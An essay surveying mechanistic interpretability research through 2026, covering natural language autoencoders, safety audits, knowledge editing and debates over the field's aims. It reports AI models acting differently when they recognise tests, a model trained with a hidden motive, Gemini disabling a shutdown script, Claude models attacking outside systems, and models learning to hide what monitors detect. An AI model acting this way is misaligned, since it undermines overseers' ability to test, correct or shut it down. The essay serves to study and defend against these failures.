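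A natural language autoencoder describes activations in text without a researcher having to ask the right question. At Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to turn an activation into a short text and another to turn the text back into an activation, rewarding accurate reconstruction. After this training, the texts accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activations, up from 30–40% after initial training on summaries written by Claude.

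An explanation can get a good reconstruction score even if it is false. For one prompt about a rabbit and a carrot, the explanation included a quotation about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such false claims were common and did not become rarer with training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring words were more likely to be true. Claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to check than claims about the prompt, which anyone can read.

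One way to test an explanation is to intervene on the model. When a model was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the researchers changed the explanation to mention a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. The steering worked about half the time. The researchers also used explanations to find a fault in the training data of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker, and the team then found translated prompts paired with untranslated answers.

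The method also helped AI auditors investigate a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive, though the auditors still failed in most attempts. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors without access to the training data found the motive 12–15% of the time with the new method and less than 3% of the time with other tools. The method also takes too much computation for continuous monitoring, because it generates hundreds of words for each activation.

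### Monitoring for unsafe behaviour

Sharkey and colleagues thought that using a model's internals in safety tests was probably already feasible, even with shallow descriptions of them. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year supports this view. A model may behave better when it recognises a safety test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that such recognition partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

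Anthropic therefore looked for representations of being tested. *Tim Hua's Shortform* explains that the researchers used sparse autoencoder latents and pairs of prompts that described a scenario as real or fictional. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* adds that a representation of "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during training. When the researchers used steering to suppress such representations, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. The reported rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8% with suppression.

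The 0% result was therefore too reassuring. But steering can disturb a model in other ways, so the 8% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use. The audit is also one of the better arguments for sparse autoencoders, because the auditors used them to find concepts that were affecting a safety test.

Natural language autoencoders have since given further evidence of unspoken test awareness. Anthropic found signs of it in Claude Opus 4.6 in 16% of transcripts from a test for destructive coding, where the model never said it suspected a test, and on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a transcript if any of 50 sampled words showed signs of test awareness, so the percentages are useful mainly for comparing tests. Making the tests more realistic tended to lower the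 percentages. In its assessment of the later Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that the model's internals could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that test awareness had so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

### Editing what a model knows

If researchers could find where a model stores a fact, they might be able to change that fact without affecting unrelated ones. A model that learns a new capital for France should also change its answers to related questions, but not its answers about Italy. A 2022 method called ROME made initial progress by locating facts and editing the parameters there, but later studies found flaws in it. Patching can show that an activation matters for recalling a fact without showing that the fact is stored there and nowhere else.

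Sharkey and colleagues concluded that the field had not yet found the right components to edit. They added that such components may not exist, because knowledge may be part of large, overlapping mechanisms. They expected editing to be harder than deletion, since editing requires knowing how to change a mechanism as well as where it is. Even for deletion, methods that remove dangerous knowledge by changing activations had not produced competitive results by the time of the review.

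### Predicting behaviour and proving it safe

Tests can cover only a finite number of situations, so a more ambitious hope is to show that a network contains no mechanism that would make it deliberately misbehave. Enumerative safety, which involves checking all of a network's components for dangerous ones, could support narrower claims. For example, if none of the components related to bioweapons, the model probably could not help anyone build one. Basic descriptions of the components might be enough for this, but a dictionary that misses rare features or leaves part of the activations unexplained cannot support the claim.

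A mathematical proof would be stronger still. In 2024, Gross and colleagues used their understanding of how a one-layer transformer works to prove bounds on its accuracy at an artificial task, but with great difficulty. Other researchers have converted simple trained networks into readable programs, which are easier to verify. By 2026, proofs covered circuits in image models and, in Ladner and Althoff's work, the gap between single layers of a language model and their replacements. None of this proves that a large model will behave safely. For an AI system that acts in the world, such a proof would also need a mathematical model of the system's surroundings, which may be impossible to write down.

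In one of the review's examples of extracting knowledge, researchers found new chess concepts in the game-playing system AlphaZero and taught them to top grandmasters.

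## Policy, the field's purpose and the review's reception

Sharkey and colleagues hoped interpretability would become useful to governments as well as AI developers. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess the models' risks and report serious incidents. Tests can show that a model did something dangerous, but an investigator also needs to know why, since the cause affects how likely the behavior is to happen again.

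Interpretability might also help explain automated decisions. If a computer rejects someone's loan application, they will want to know why, and in some cases they have a legal right to an explanation. The explanation has to be true of that one decision, which is difficult for current methods because a circuit that matches the network well on average can still match it badly on a single input.

Another hope is that auditors could check whether developers have complied with the rules. The difficulty depends on the rule. An auditor can show a breach by finding one forbidden mechanism, but showing that a model has none raises the same problems as enumerative safety.

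In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team drew a similar distinction in a post about how the field could help with safety. If a model added a security hole to monitoring code, for example, the team would want to find out whether the model was scheming or just confused. The team does not plan to prove that any model is safe in general. It considers interpretability good at providing qualitative insights but weak at being complete or precise. If that is right, investigating incidents is a much more realistic use of interpretability than certifying compliance.

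Sharkey and colleagues admitted that few interpretability tools had made leading AI systems safer. This is less true in late 2026. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 exposed a misleading safety score, and the DeepMind post cites work in which probes that need little compute detected misuse of a leading model well. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey, a co-author of the review, describes how Anthropic's interpretability researchers helped investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks by Claude models on outside systems. But many of the tools that have helped are simple, and they have done more to diagnose problems than to fix them.

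### False assurance

Premature claims of understanding can do harm. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In 2023 the firm told UK lawmakers that people who wanted AI safety rules often cited the "black box" nature of the models, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The issue had not been resolved, since a full account of how a one-layer transformer adds two numbers was still a notable result that year. Lawmakers who believed the firm would have had less reason to demand tests or safeguards.

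Barez and colleagues put false confidence first among the risks of using mechanistic interpretability for safety. Even without any lobbying, a developer may trust a convincing but incomplete explanation of a model and skip the test that would have caught a problem.

### Does a method have to win?

Sharkey and colleagues left open one disagreement about the field's purpose. Some researchers think that understanding without a practical use doesn't serve that purpose. They want a method to do some job better than simpler baselines, such as prompting the model or training it on better data. If it can't, the understanding it seems to offer may be an illusion.

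Others think a young method can be worth developing before it outperforms its rivals. New methods often do worse at first than those that people have spent years improving, and a field that drops them all for this reason will miss some of the best. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford University website, lists cases where understanding models eventually proved useful. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a new attribution method and used it to find a state-of-the-art image classifier. The discovery of induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, later led to better versions of an alternative to the transformer. Both successes made models more capable, which is different from making them safer.

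The review proposes pursuing the science and the engineering together as a compromise. Few people would object, but this doesn't help a funder divide a budget or decide when a method has underperformed for too long.

### What happened to the review

The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Other interpretability* page, part of a survey of work in 2025, lists the review among the field's outputs. The review's influence is hard to separate from its authors' later work. Lucius Bushnaq, a co-author, later led the parameter decomposition of a small language model, which took up the review's call for very different ways of splitting networks. Atticus Geiger, another co-author, helped build the MIB benchmark. Both lines of work might well have gone ahead without the review, and the decomposition work had begun before it came out.

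The larger argument about the field's purpose was mostly not a response to the review, though several of the review's authors took part and reached different conclusions.

### DeepMind's turn to practical tests

On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had turned away from complete reverse engineering. Three of the eight authors, Neel Nanda, Arthur Conmy and Bilal Chughtai, had also co-written the review.

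The team now works toward goals that matter for the safety of future AI. Its researchers usually can't test such a goal directly, so they choose a proxy task, an objective test they can run on today's models. They try the simplest methods first. They can still follow their curiosity, but only for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, before they check whether their findings help with some task.

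In one of their own cases, the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve maths problems on a computer and told it that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown before it had finished. The model sometimes disabled a script to prevent this, which can look like an attempt at self-preservation. The researchers first read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the maths or allow the shutdown. When they told it that the shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied, so they never had to look at its activations.

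Nanda and colleagues accept that this is broader than mechanistic interpretability, but they don't think the label matters. Their best argument is the field's record. They believe networks have some legible structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Researchers have got useful results from the legible part but have made little progress on the rest, and complete reverse engineering would have to explain both.

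Proxy tasks can mislead people too. The team points out that a lie detector that only catches models writing "I should lie now" would do very well on a test made of such cases but miss strategic deception. Sharkey and colleagues' worry about toy models applies here, since today's models are stand-ins for more dangerous ones.

The team calls for more practical work at the margin but doesn't want ambitious work to stop. It admits that it is hard to tell how crowded each approach is. Rough estimates support its impression that reverse engineering is more crowded. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Reverse engineering* page gives the equivalent of 100–200 full-time researchers, while *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) gives 30–60 for pragmatic interpretability. Nanda and colleagues say they would change their minds and welcome a highly complex method, including one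 that came out of reverse engineering, if it verifiably did better on an important task.

### The case for full understanding

One objection to DeepMind's approach is that it would steer people away from discovery. A critic commenting on the post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and their team disagrees about how much of it to do. But they expect researchers to do too much of it because it is the work they enjoy most. They describe the two-week limit as a point for deciding whether to continue. That partly answers the objection, but researchers who have to justify an idea every two weeks will probably choose different ideas.

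Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defends the original goal more fully. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but gives a personal view. He compares practical methods to finding a bug by having a program print messages as it runs, where each message gives a little information and the overall picture can be misleading. He compares the original goal to using a debugger, which lets the programmer inspect the program directly and discover several wrong assumptions at once. He also expects advanced AI to differ greatly from current models, and argues that someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of knowing when it will stop working.

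Gao agrees that the field needs measurable progress, and he thinks ambitious research can supply it. One test replaces a model's activations with values predicted from a written explanation of its features. If the explanation is good, the model should perform as well as before. Another test, causal scrubbing, swaps in activations from other inputs wherever an explanation implies the swap should make no difference. Every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests he and his colleagues can devise, so researchers use weaker tests and try to progress to stronger ones.

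Gao sees smaller circuits as a sign of progress. The 2022 circuit for the Mary-and-John task used more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and left the MLPs unexplained. In OpenAI's weight-sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons can explain a behaviour of similar complexity, and the circuits pass a slightly stricter test. The comparison favours the new method, because the 2022 team had to explain a model that already existed. Gao acknowledges this difference but thinks the techniques could extend to existing models. His next milestone is a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model.

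One person who replied to Gao questioned whether full understanding is possible. They argued that the world is very detailed, that AI models absorb much of that detail, and that no person can hold it all in mind. Answering one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, they said, because some hidden part of the model could always invalidate the answer. They also found it unclear why anyone should call the aim ambitious if it is only to be more reliable than other methods.

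Another reply supported Gao by pointing to a limit on practical methods. Developers who use a signal from inside a model to decide how to train it reward the model for hiding whatever the signal detects. A deeper understanding might be harder to evade and could let developers correct the underlying cause. The respondent was willing to call a research programme promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. On that timescale, a few years without practical results are little evidence against it. Gao's position would be weaker if the strongest tests still gave scores of zero after several more years, or if small models became readable but larger ones turned out to work differently.

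New evidence in Gao's favour came from Goodfire, the company where Sharkey now works. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition, some of which he had helped produce. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image network InceptionV1 that seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons, and they thought this stored the feature for later use. He now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons.

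Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed interpretable. After Cammarata made ordinary improvements to the network's design, keeping its size and training data the same, he judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also made preliminary estimates for the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% had one main function, 7% had two related functions, and he did not yet understand 2–4%. He thinks many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things began with one meaning and expanded from it. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

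If Cammarata is right, researchers could study neurons directly, and much of the work on dictionaries has tried to separate things that were never mixed. He presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included. In a reply titled *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) notes a related Goodfire finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised one kind of model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. But the writer adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the results apply to those companies' unpublished designs, and recalls that the field began partly as a way to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A label that fits a neuron on ordinary text may not fit it in those situations.

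### Hendrycks's objection

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the search for mechanisms was a mistake from the start. He co-wrote a 2025 article making this case, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. A large network is a complex system, and he doubts that anyone can compress its billions of interacting parameters into an explanation short enough for a person to follow. He thinks AI researchers should start with large-scale patterns in a model's representations, just as weather forecasters work without tracking individual molecules. When DeepMind announced its change of strategy, he called the outcome entirely foreseeable and noted that he had left interpretability off a list of research problems in 2021.

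The record since then supports Hendrycks more on methods than on the whole field. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, sparse autoencoders did not beat simple steering vectors at suppressing test awareness. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, drew much the same lesson from that case. Steering is close to the approach Hendrycks favours and helped develop. But Sharkey and colleagues include concept-based methods in mechanistic interpretability, so part of their disagreement with him is about what the term covers. The best evidence against him would be a detailed account of a mechanism in a leading model that let researchers predict or repair something they could not with probes, steering or better data.

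### Anthropic's aims

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, set the company a goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He thought the field was in a race with the growing power of AI. The goal was practical, but at the time Anthropic's interpretability team was mainly pursuing it through reverse engineering.

By December 2026 that had changed. Lindsey writes that over the past year the team has focused more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing how models think at different levels of abstraction. The team's practical work includes monitoring models for unstated misaligned intentions and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team is also concerned with how alignment training generalises, because in its experience the training often generalises poorly.

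Anthropic and DeepMind have therefore moved in the same direction, but they work differently. In 2025, Lindsey told Nanda and colleagues that he found objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research. His group of five preferred to start with an interesting question and try every available tool until they understood what was going on. Nanda and colleagues considered the group unusually successful but doubted that most researchers could work that way.

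Lindsey's reasons for the change also complicate the argument about baselines. Reading Gemini's written reasoning was enough to explain its resistance to shutdown in 2025. But Anthropic has found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Examining a model's internals might therefore be less useful than reading its reasoning today but become the only option later. It might also fail, since written explanations of activations have included false claims. Anthropic's extra effort will be easier to justify if internal monitors catch serious misbehaviour that careful readers of the same transcripts miss than if those readers keep catching nearly everything.

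### The list of open problems in 2026

Stella Biderman and Mor Geva co-wrote both the review and the survey that Barez and colleagues published in November 2026. Naomi Saphra also co-wrote the survey, although she had earlier criticised how people use the word "mechanistic". The survey treats pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six research orientations, and its chapter on open problems has seven headings.

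Several problems the review describes are still open. Researchers need better evaluations and benchmarks, and their explanations are incomplete and hard to scale. Barez and colleagues discuss the difference between an interpretation and the truth under the heading of an "ontology question". This continues the review's search for a network's natural units.

The first heading, on when mechanistic understanding is necessary at all, is new. In January 2025 Sharkey and colleagues mostly discussed how to obtain such understanding and what to do with it. Another new heading covers "proxy fidelity", or how well a stand-in matches what it represents. The review covered parts of that problem when it discussed reconstruction error and how to test explanations. Whether methods will transfer beyond transformers has also become a more prominent question.

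Other problems no longer have their own headings. The survey now includes designing networks that are easier to decompose and studying how abilities form in training among its methods. It has no heading for extracting knowledge from models, such as AlphaZero's chess concepts, or for the hopes for regulation expressed in the review. The only heading that mentions governance is about AI systems that carry out interpretability research themselves.
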